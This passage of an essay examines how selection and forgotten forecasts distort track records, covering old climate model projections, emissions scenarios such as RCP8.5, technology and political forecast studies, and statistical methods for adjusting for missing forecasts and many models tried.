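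In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 20 that were neutral and 44 that pointed to warming. Of the 51 papers that took a side, 86 percent had the direction right. Someone who had heard only of the cooling papers would put that figure at zero. The count covers only the direction of change, and other readers might classify some papers differently, but they would have to reclassify many to reverse a ratio of about six to one.

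In another famous failed forecast, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, but all five became cheaper. *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2009) uses the bet as a warning to forecasters who think the past is no longer a guide. Far fewer people have heard of the UN's 1970s projection of world population in 2000, which was about 1 percent too high.

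In cases like these, selection makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose that 40 of 200 forecasts come true, and that people remember 30 of the 160 misses because they were spectacular, but only 4 of the hits. The success rate among remembered forecasts is then 4 out of 34, or 12 percent, while the true rate is 20 percent. Selection can bias the rate in either direction, and the only way to find out which in a particular field is to count all the hits and misses.

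### Seventeen projections chosen by a rule

Hausfather and colleagues chose which old climate models to score by a rule instead of by reputation. For the years before the early 1990s, they searched for papers that projected global temperatures for at least two dates and also gave future concentrations of carbon dioxide. Eleven papers qualified, with 14 projections between them. After that, modellers worked mostly through the IPCC and the international model comparisons, so Hausfather and colleagues used the IPCC's reports. The reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001 brought the total to 17 projections. They left the 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data was too little to show much.

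They compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. The table gives the projections' median skill scores against a "no change" baseline, and notes the direction of the error where a projection was inconsistent. "Response" is the amount of warming for a given change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors.

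| Projection | Period | Skill on warming | Skill on response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41, too strong |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19, too little | 0.42, too weak |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67, too much | 0.79 |
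| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76, too much | 0.82 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77, too little | 0.87 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38, too much | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48, too much | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66, too little | 0.28, too strong |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
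| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC 1996 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the warming that occurred. Four projected too much warming and three too little, so the errors show no strong bias in either direction.

A short or noisy record makes the consistency test easier to pass. Schneider and Thompson's projection failed with a skill score of 0.76, while the IPCC's 1990 projection passed with 0.63, probably because its shorter record leaves more room for natural variation. The skill scores are therefore a better guide to which projections came closest.

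### Allowing for wrong inputs

The main input to these projections is forcing, the push that greenhouse gases and other causes give to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing grew significantly faster or slower than it did in reality. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated the implied transient climate response:

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

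The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming a doubling would cause at that rate. Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of extra forcing, but the world warms by 0.45°C because forcing rises by only 0.9 watts. The projection is a third too warm, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics passes the test.

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five projections that had failed on temperature now passed, but Mitchell's, which had the second-best temperature score in the table, now failed. Mitchell's model responded roughly 59 percent too strongly to forcing, so its forcing must have grown at only about 1/1.59, or 63 percent, of the real rate for the temperature to come out nearly right. The same two errors offset each other to a smaller extent in the projections by Manabe,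 Benson and Broecker.

In Hansen's scenario B, forcing grew 27 percent faster than it did in reality, and temperature rose 54 percent faster. The model therefore warmed about 21 percent too much for a given amount of forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), though that difference is within the uncertainty.

Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, published the blog post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* in 2019. In the comments, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Pielke agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use, but he preferred to find the scenario whose inputs came closest to reality and compare its temperatures directly with observations. He considered scenarios A and B fair choices because their carbon dioxide was about right. However, other gases made the total forcing in both scenarios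 grow too fast, by 97 percent in A. Pielke's method works when one scenario matches the real forcing, and none of Hansen's three did.

Another commenter compared Hansen to a doctor who tells a patient the risks of smoking one or two packs a day. The doctor's figures aren't wrong if the patient smokes one and a half.

The method assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing, which fails if forcing changes abruptly. In Hansen's scenario C, forcing levels off after 2000, but the model keeps warming because its oceans are still responding to earlier increases. This makes its response look too strong. Nobody can measure total forcing directly, so Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 estimates of it. The resulting ranges are wide, and the score for Manabe's response could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. Some of the 14 projections may have passed only because the real forcing is so uncertain.

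### What the forgotten projections change

About two years before the study appeared, Hausfather (2017), one of its authors, collected "prominent" projections for Carbon Brief in *How well have climate models projected global warming?* and concluded that all had come reasonably close. It covered ten of the 17 projections in the later count. The average skill score on warming is 0.71 for those ten and 0.69 for the seven that the rule added, so searching systematically instead of choosing by reputation hardly changed the average.

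People had forgotten both a bad failure and several good forecasts. The 2017 list omitted Rasool and Schneider's projection, which had by far the lowest score. The other six missing projections average 0.78, which is better than the prominent ones, mainly because Hansen's 1988 scenarios are famous and did poorly. The two kinds of forgetting almost cancelled out in this field, but nobody could have known that without looking for the missing projections.

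Rasool and Schneider's paper is also one of the seven that Peterson and his co-authors counted as pointing to cooling. Schmidt attributes its weak response mainly to two omissions in how the model treated the upper atmosphere and water vapour's absorption of sunlight. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975 and redid the calculation with Thompson in 1981, which raised the skill score from 0.19 to 0.76. A reader who knew only the corrected version would overrate Schneider's early forecasting.

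The rule still leaves some selection, because it requires figures for both temperature and carbon dioxide and so excludes forecasts made only in words. None of the other six cooling papers is among the 17. If all six had qualified and failed, the share of projections consistent with observed warming would drop from 10 out of 17 to 10 out of 23, or 43 percent. That is a worst case, because the rule also excluded many papers that correctly expected warming.

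Hansen's two papers account for five of the 17 entries because their scenarios are counted separately. If each source counts once, with scenario B for Hansen's 1988 paper, nine or ten of the 14 sources were consistent on warming, depending on which of his 1981 scenarios one uses, and 12 were consistent on response. Both rates are slightly higher than when every scenario counts, so counting scenarios separately did not make the models look more accurate.

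The effect of relying on IPCC reports for later years is harder to assess. The IPCC's main projections summarised the work of many modellers, so extreme results from individual groups had little influence on them. A search of all papers published since the mid-1990s would probably find a wider spread of successes and failures, but it would take much more work.

### The dispute over the "no change" baseline

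All 17 projections beat "no change", even Rasool and Schneider's. Green and colleagues had argued in 2009 that this baseline would be very hard to beat. They pointed to an 800,000-year record of Antarctic temperatures, which shows large swings but no obvious trend. They also tested the baseline by using each year's global temperature from 1850 onwards as the forecast for every later year, up to a century ahead. The average error was 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50. They concluded from these small errors that even perfect forecasts would hardly help policymakers. They forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008.

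They also tested the IPCC's projection from the early 1990s that the world would warm by 0.03°C a year. The table shows the total error of this projection divided by that of a "no change" forecast, so a figure below 1 means the IPCC's projection had the smaller error.

| Period and starting point | Data | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 | Thermometers | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 | Satellites | 1.82 |
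| 1992–2008, starting from every year | Thermometers | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008, starting from every year | Satellites | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975, starting from every year | Thermometers | 7.67 |

The IPCC's rate did badly from 1991 partly because Mount Pinatubo erupted that June and cooled the planet for about two years. Green and colleagues acknowledged that 17 years was a short test, and added a much longer one, from 1851 to 1975, to show how to do it properly. But they didn't account for the projection's assumption about greenhouse gases in the longer test. The IPCC expected warming of 0.03°C a year if greenhouse gases continued to increase rapidly in the 21st century. Between 1850 and 1975, carbon dioxide rose from about 285 to 331 parts per million, which produces about a fifth of the forcing of a doubling. At 1.8°C per doubling, that implies about 0.4°C of warming. Green and colleagues instead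 applied the IPCC's rate to all 125 years, as if it had projected 0.03 × 125, or 3.75°C.

The forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes replied in 2011 with six simple methods that extended recent patterns in temperature. Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013), in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, report that these methods, with an average trend of only 0.007°C a year, also beat the IPCC's rate over the 20 years to 2007. But their errors were no smaller on average than those of the "no change" forecast, and were nearly 8 percent larger at horizons of 11 to 20 years. A combination of methods had errors 8 percent smaller than those of "no change".

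Armstrong had also challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to a bet on global temperatures from 2008 to 2017. Armstrong would forecast no change, and Gore would take the IPCC's figure of 0.03°C of warming a year. After five years, the no-change forecast was ahead in 40 of 60 months, and its total error was 14 percent smaller than that of the IPCC figure.

Later warming settled much of the dispute. If temperatures follow a steady trend, a projected warming rate is more accurate than a forecast of no change when it is less than twice the real rate. The IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year is therefore more accurate if the world warms by more than 0.015°C a year. Since the early 1990s, it has warmed by roughly 0.02°C a year. The IPCC's rate was about 50 percent too high, but its error was still about half that of the no-change forecast. A projected trend of 0.007°C a year would have reduced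 that forecast's error by about a third. In NASA's record, 2023 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2008 and 2024 about 0.7°C warmer, so the forecast that every year would stay within 0.5°C of 2008 failed less than 15 years after its publication.

Green and colleagues were right that a model should beat a simple benchmark, but "no change" is no longer a demanding one. Extending the 1970–2000 warming trend would have been about as accurate as the IPCC's 2001 projection. The best evidence of skill comes from models published in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have predicted more cooling, but most of the models correctly predicted warming.

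### How emissions scenarios scored

If a climate model's score excludes errors in its inputs, those errors count against whoever chose the inputs. Most of the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Early modellers usually chose their own inputs. Today separate teams build emissions scenarios from assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, so those scenarios can be scored too.

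Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the baseline scenarios in two sets with what happened. One set came from the IPCC's fifth assessment report and the other from the scenarios behind its sixth. Baseline scenarios assume either no climate policy or no new climate policy. Between 2005 and 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83 percent of the baseline scenarios in the older set and 73 percent in the newer one.

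To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy

The growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions, so comparing each factor's projected and actual rates shows how much it contributed to the error. Suppose a scenario has population growing by 1.2 percent a year, GDP per person growing by 2.5 percent, energy per unit of GDP falling by 1.5 percent, and emissions per unit of energy staying constant. Emissions then grow by 2.2 percent a year. If GDP per person actually grows by only 1.5 percent, emissions grow by 1.2 percent a year. After 12 years, emissions are up by about 15 percent instead of the projected 30 percent.

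Slower growth in GDP per person was the main reason for the gap. The projections of population and of global energy use per unit of GDP were quite accurate. The 2008–2009 recession explains most of the economic error in rich countries but little of it elsewhere. Burgess and colleagues doubt that the economy will make up the difference soon. If growth falls short of the original projection by 1 percentage point a year for 15 years, it has to exceed that projection by 0.75 points a year for the next 20 years to catch up.

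The scenarios' assumption of little or no climate policy probably doesn't excuse the gap, since such policy is unlikely to have made economies all over the world grow more slowly than expected. Still, the 83 percent figure is weak evidence of a general bias. It covers a single 12-year period, and an outcome in the lowest 17 percent of a fair range would occur about one time in six by chance. Many of the scenarios also share models and assumptions, so they are far from independent.

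### The end of the highest pathway

The best-known emissions scenario is RCP8.5, which modellers published in 2011 and named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The IPCC's best estimate was that this would warm the world by 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century. Emissions stayed close to RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, so someone who scored the scenario in 2012 would have found a good match. Emissions then levelled off, and over the past decade they have been closer to the much lower RCP4.5.

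In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for CMIP7, the new round of the international model comparison, published a set with lower maximum emissions than the previous one. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. The new high scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, estimate its warming in 2100 at about 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The designers also dropped the lowest pathways because emissions in the 2020s have been too high for them. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was no longer possible to limit warming to 1.5°C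 in the short or medium term.

Pielke, a co-author of the Burgess study, objects to the words "have become". In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026), he argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start because it required far too much coal and too many people. He blames a decision to give climate modellers forcing pathways before anyone had worked out what kind of society could produce them, which he says created a "plausibility vacuum". According to Pielke, three of the four economic models behind the original pathways could not reach 8.5 watts per square metre under any assumptions. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways built without climate policy, so researchers who needed a no-policy scenario used it as the expected future. Its designers had warned against comparing the pathways in this way.

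Smith disagrees about the starting point, saying that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but became one because the world slowed the growth of emissions. In the decade before modellers published the scenario, global emissions rose by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new set of scenarios, says RCP8.5 was always a low-probability, high-risk scenario.

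The disagreement affects how to score the scenario. If RCP8.5 was a realistic picture of a world without climate policy, the gap between it and today's path measures what policy and technology have achieved. If it was never realistic, much of the gap comes from an error in the original scenario. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept part of Pielke's argument. RCP8.5 stood at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time, so they compare today's path with the average baseline. That average leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and current policies to about 2.8°C, so they estimate real progress at 0.7°C. Starting from RCP8.5 would give 1.7°C.

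Their estimate is more reasonable, but it assumes the average baseline is correct. Burgess and colleagues found that baselines tended to assume too much economic growth, and correcting for that would make the estimated progress smaller. The estimate could also be too low, because the baselines come from a database published in 2022 and already include some of the fall in clean energy prices.

RCP8.5 may now be remembered as a failed forecast, as global cooling is. In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC doesn't produce these scenarios and that RCP8.5 was never a forecast. Its designers didn't intend it as one, but many researchers presented it as "business as usual", and Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "a reasonable criticism".

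Replacing old scenarios is normal practice. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, notes that every round of the comparison since the late 1990s has had a new set. Unlike Samuelson's textbook chart, the old sets remain public, and the designers have explained why they changed them. But the new scenarios start from actual emissions in 2023, so their match with earlier years is not evidence of skill. Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, so the scenarios can't be tested for calibration. The claim that the top scenario is "as high as plausible" is the easiest to check, because it will be wrong if emissions rise above that scenario.

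### Sea-level projections

The choice of report also affects how accurate sea-level forecasts appear. Törnqvist and his colleagues' 2025 comparison used the IPCC's 1996 projection, which was only about a centimetre too low after 30 years. The IPCC's 1990 report projected a rise of about 20 centimetres by 2030 if emissions continued as usual. At the observed pace of about 3 centimetres a decade, with some acceleration, the rise from 1990 to 2030 will be closer to 13 centimetres, so the 1990 projection will probably be about 50 percent too high.

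Wrong inputs could explain part of that error. Forcing in the 1990 report grew 55 percent faster than actual forcing, according to Hausfather and colleagues. But sea level responds slowly, and the ratio of warming to forcing doesn't apply to it, so a fair correction would need its own formula.

The 1996 report, by contrast, projected too little warming. Hausfather's 2017 article found that its projected warming was about 28 percent too slow between 1990 and 2016, partly because it assumed a lower climate sensitivity than scientists do now. Its projection of sea-level rise was almost right, even though it underestimated both warming and the melting of the ice sheets.

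## How to rebuild a track record and adjust for what is lost

The IPCC's old sea-level projections are easy to compare because its old reports are easy to find. Most forecasts have no such archive, so anyone who wants a fair success rate for a whole field has to recover as many old forecasts as possible and then adjust for those still missing.

### Recovering old forecasts

Recovery takes five steps:

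1. Define the full set of forecasts by subject, period and due date. "Forecasts of world population in 2000 published between 1950 and 1980" describes a set that someone could complete, but "well-known population forecasts" does not.
2. Search sources that people compiled before they knew the outcomes, such as library catalogues, conference programmes and reviews. The Department of Energy's report on energy forecasts from the 1970s is a good example.
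3. Fix the rules for including and scoring forecasts before looking up outcomes. A written search rule, like the one for old temperature projections, also lets others check the selection.
4. Keep every edition of a forecast under its own date, so that a revision can't replace a version that failed.
5. Count each model once. A model that appears in ten reports, or offers five scenarios, has not succeeded ten or five times.

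Setting the rules in advance is hard because researchers usually know roughly how things turned out. A forecast of "widespread" video calls may seem clear enough to score if it came true and too vague if it didn't. It helps if one person selects the forecasts and another looks up the outcomes.

Search engines are a poor substitute for sources from the time. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 forecasting questions each. The filters often let through information from after the chosen date, for example on pages that had changed since then. The paper recommends searching frozen, dated copies of the web. *Hindcast* (2026) uses a fixed archive of Reddit posts for the same reason. Both papers are about testing language models on past questions, but anyone looking for old forecasts online faces the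 same problem.

### What studies of technology forecasts found

Researchers have rebuilt several track records for technology forecasts, with very different results. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used 300 forecasts that they had analysed for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length early or late. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

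About 38 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were left out as outliers. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A scoring rule based on dates therefore favours quantitative methods.

Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, extended the work to 2,092 forecasts in 2012. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, short-range forecasts were again more accurate. Forecasters in the larger sample tended to predict events too late, a bias the first study had not found.

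Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, followed a plan registered in advance. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, looking for authors who had seriously tried to say which futures were likely and who wrote for a demanding audience, so the results may not apply to more casual forecasts. Contrary to the plan, Mullins dropped one document because it only quoted other people's forecasts, and Open Philanthropy added others to reach its target of 400 checked forecasts.

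The remaining 16 documents contained 769 forecasts, and 761 were clear enough to score. Mullins's team established the outcomes of 435 and counted 152 as successes, or 35 percent. The documents included three of the world models from the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* and Mesarovic and Pestel's book each had two successes out of three, and Leontief's United Nations study had four out of 16.

Success rates were almost the same for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years. But the scoring rule gives longer forecasts more room for error. A ten-year forecast has to be within three years of the event, while a 30-year forecast can be nine years off.

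Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, and concluded that all seven forecasting methods in the sample did better than guessing. The statistical test doesn't support this conclusion, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time, which is below the estimate for guessing. But that estimate assumes that every predicted event happens within 59 years. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis were about events that had happened, so a more realistic success rate for guessing is about 12 percent.

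Those 423 forecasts exclude 12 that were more than 23 years off. All 12 failed, so leaving them out raised the success rate from 34.9 to 35.9 percent, a small survivorship bias within the study.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that forecast military technology in 2020, and kept five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. They removed statements that were too vague, too sensitive to check or outside their expertise in ground warfare. They then merged similar statements, which left 81. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored each statement from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76.

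Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it arrived. Under Mullins's rule, a 1996 forecast for 2020 succeeds only if the technology arrives between 2013 and 2027. A forecast of a technology that arrived in 2005 would therefore succeed only under Kott and Perconti's rule.

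The 0.76 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. One statement predicted a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, a military tiltrotor, had first flown in 1989. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of their sources had predicted, which they acknowledge as a serious limitation. They scored the forecasts two years before the due date, but this probably made the result slightly too low, because they counted technologies that had not yet arrived as failures instead of leaving them out. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) still put the accuracy at 76 percent or better and recommended such forecasts to NATO.

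Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) avoided selection by scoring all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Result |
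|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Long-range part of 300 | 11 or more | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event close to the predicted year | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 | Working system by 2020 | 0.76 (average score) |
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Good and timely, according to a panel | Under 50% |

Averaging these results would make little sense because they measure different things. In two of the studies, though, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the others. About 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles.

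Researchers usually drop vague forecasts, which hides how many there were. When Dan Luu scored well-known futurists, he instead listed those whose predictions were too few or too vague to rate. Luu listed the writer John Naisbitt as too vague and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 percent.

### Why Muehlhauser learned little from these studies

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study and wrote Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, found it difficult to learn much from such work, for seven reasons. Vague wording, outcomes that nobody can check, missing probabilities and missing baselines make it hard to tell how good the forecasts were. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. Most of the studies were not designed as experiments, so they cannot show why some forecasts did better than others. Results for one kind of forecast may not apply to another, especially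 if the forecasters had different training.

Muehlhauser also found that Mullins's team had wrongly scored every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The team marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 percent, but the team counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, too early under the 30 percent rule. Other forecasts, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, didn't predict when something would happen.

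The 35 percent success rate is therefore an unreliable measure of how well people forecast. The collection is more valuable because the team published every forecast and the evidence used to judge it, so anyone can rescore the forecasts with a better rule.

### Political forecasts 25 years later

In 2019 Muehlhauser hoped to learn more from Philip Tetlock's 25-year forecasts once they came due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have now scored some of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

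Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The table shows average scores for the 25-year forecasts.

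| Forecast | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Baseline: the actual frequency of change for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Baseline: no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The experts had a skill score of 0.58 on nuclear powers and 0.35 on borders, measured against a forecast of "no change". They also beat the other baseline, although it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On average, nuclear experts gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders.

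This is good evidence that people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead. Tetlock kept the original answers, so failed forecasts could not drop out of the record. But the nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and on at most 15 experts.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slowly changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. Each subject had to have a rate of change between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years. If they judged this from what happened, their choice of subjects depended partly on the outcomes. They acknowledge that sceptics can attribute the results to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Tetlock's original project also asked for 25-year forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions and of disasters such as mass starvation. Scoring those would help show whether the two published subjects are typical.

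### Adjusting for forecasts that stay lost

Suppose a bibliography from 1980 lists 100 forecasts for 2010. A reviewer finds 40 of them, and 28 are right, so the visible success rate is 70 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 28 percent, if the other 60 were all wrong, to 88 percent, if they were all right. These bounds require no assumption about why forecasts are missing, but they are wide.

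The same method works for Mullins's study. The team didn't determine the outcomes of 326 of the 761 usable forecasts, because it ran out of time or couldn't find enough information. The success rate for all 761 therefore lies between 20 percent (152/761), if all 326 failed, and 63 percent (478/761), if all 326 succeeded.

In the example, the reviewer can narrow the range by choosing 15 of the 60 missing forecasts at random and making a special effort to trace them. If 3 of the 15 are right, or 20 percent, that suggests about 12 of the 60 are right. Adding the 28 correct forecasts already found gives 40 out of 100, an estimated success rate of 40 percent.

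Fifteen forecasts are a small sample. A standard 95 percent range for 3 out of 15 runs from about 7 to 45 percent, or 4 to 27 successes among the 60. That puts the success rate for all 100 between about 32 and 55 percent, well below the visible 70 percent even at the top of the range.

The reviewer has to choose the 15 at random, because the 15 that are easiest to find may resemble the first 40 more than the rest. Some of the 15 may also be impossible to trace. If the reviewer finds only 12, and 3 of those are right, the 3 that are missing could all be right or all be wrong, so the estimate becomes a range from 40 to 52 percent, before allowing for the small sample.

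Another way to reach 40 percent is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample:

success rate = sum of weights of correct forecasts ÷ sum of all weights

The reviewer includes all of the first 40 forecasts, so each has a weight of 1. Each of the other 60 had a 15 in 60 chance of being traced, so each traced forecast has a weight of 4. The weighted total is 28 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 40 for correct forecasts and 40 × 1 + 15 × 4 = 100 for all forecasts, so the estimated accuracy is 40 percent. Without the weights, the reviewer would get 31 out of 55, or 56 percent, because the 15 traced forecasts would not also represent the 45 that are still missing.

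Inverse weighting works here because the reviewer drew the 15 at random and knows their chance of selection, but nobody knows the chance that an old forecast would survive until the first search. A reviewer might estimate it from something visible, such as the type of publication. Suppose 40 of the 100 forecasts were in books and 60 were in reports. The reviewer found 30 of the forecasts in books, of which 24 were right, and 10 of those in reports, of which 4 were right. Weighting the books by 40/30 and the reports by 60/10 gives an estimate of 32 + 24 = 56 correct forecasts out of 100. This removes only part of the bias, because among both books and reports, correct forecasts were easier to find than wrong ones.

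If the reviewer traces no missing forecasts, the answer depends entirely on how much easier correct forecasts are to find:

| Chance of finding a correct forecast, compared with a wrong one | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 82% |
| The same | 70% |
| Twice as high | 54% |
| 3.5 times as high | 40% |
| 6 times as high | 28% |

All of these rates are equally consistent with the 40 forecasts the reviewer found, so it is impossible to determine which rate is correct from those 40 alone. A reviewer who can't trace a random sample should publish a table like this instead of a single figure.

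The reviewer also needs to know how many forecasts were made. Without a bibliography, the reviewer can estimate the total from two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 40 forecasts, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The first search found 12/30 of what the second found. If it also found 12/30 of all the forecasts, the total is 40 ÷ (12/30), or 100. This assumes that the searches are independent. In practice, both tend to find the same famous forecasts, which makes the estimate too low.

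### Allowing for the number of models tried

Even with a complete record, the best model's score is partly luck. In 2000 the economist Halbert White published a test called the reality check, which Sullivan and colleagues used on their 7,846 trading rules. It asks whether the best model beat a baseline by more than luck would explain, given how many models people tried. It works as follows:

1. For each model and each period, subtract the model's error from the baseline's error. A positive result means that the model did better.
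2. Average these differences for each model, and note the largest average. This is the winner's lead.
3. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one, with repeats. Using blocks keeps persistent errors together. Use the same blocks for every model.
4. Recalculate each model's average in the artificial history and subtract its real average, which leaves only the effect of luck. Note the largest result among all the models.
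5. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which luck produced a lead at least as large as the winner's real one.

The test must include the losing models because it compares the winner with the luckiest of all the models tried. Suppose the winner's lead is 2.6 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. A single model with no skill has a 0.5 percent chance of a lead that large. With ten independent models like this, the chance that at least one does so well is about 5 percent, and with 100 it is 37 percent. If people tried 100 models and 90 have been forgotten, the test will give 5 percent when the right answer is 37 percent.

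Adding many models that are much worse than the baseline can also distort the result in the other direction, by making it harder for a good model to pass White's test. This happens because the test treats every model as if it might be as good as the baseline. Peter Hansen published a modified test in 2005 that reduces this problem.

In 2011 Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published the model confidence set, which needs no baseline. The procedure starts with all the models and again uses artificial histories to test whether they could be equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the model with the worst record relative to the others, allowing for luck, and tests the rest. It stops when the remaining models could plausibly be equally accurate. With a 95 percent confidence level and enough data, the final set has at least a 95 percent chance of containing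 the best model.

The size of the final set shows how well the data distinguish between the models. If five models have average errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5, the procedure might remove the last two and keep three. With less data it might keep all five, and it would then be wrong to call the first one the best.

The model confidence set must also include the losing models when it is computed. Suppose 100 models are equally good, and someone keeps only the three with the luckiest records and compares them with a new model that is just as good. The procedure may reject the new model because it can't account for the 97 missing ones.

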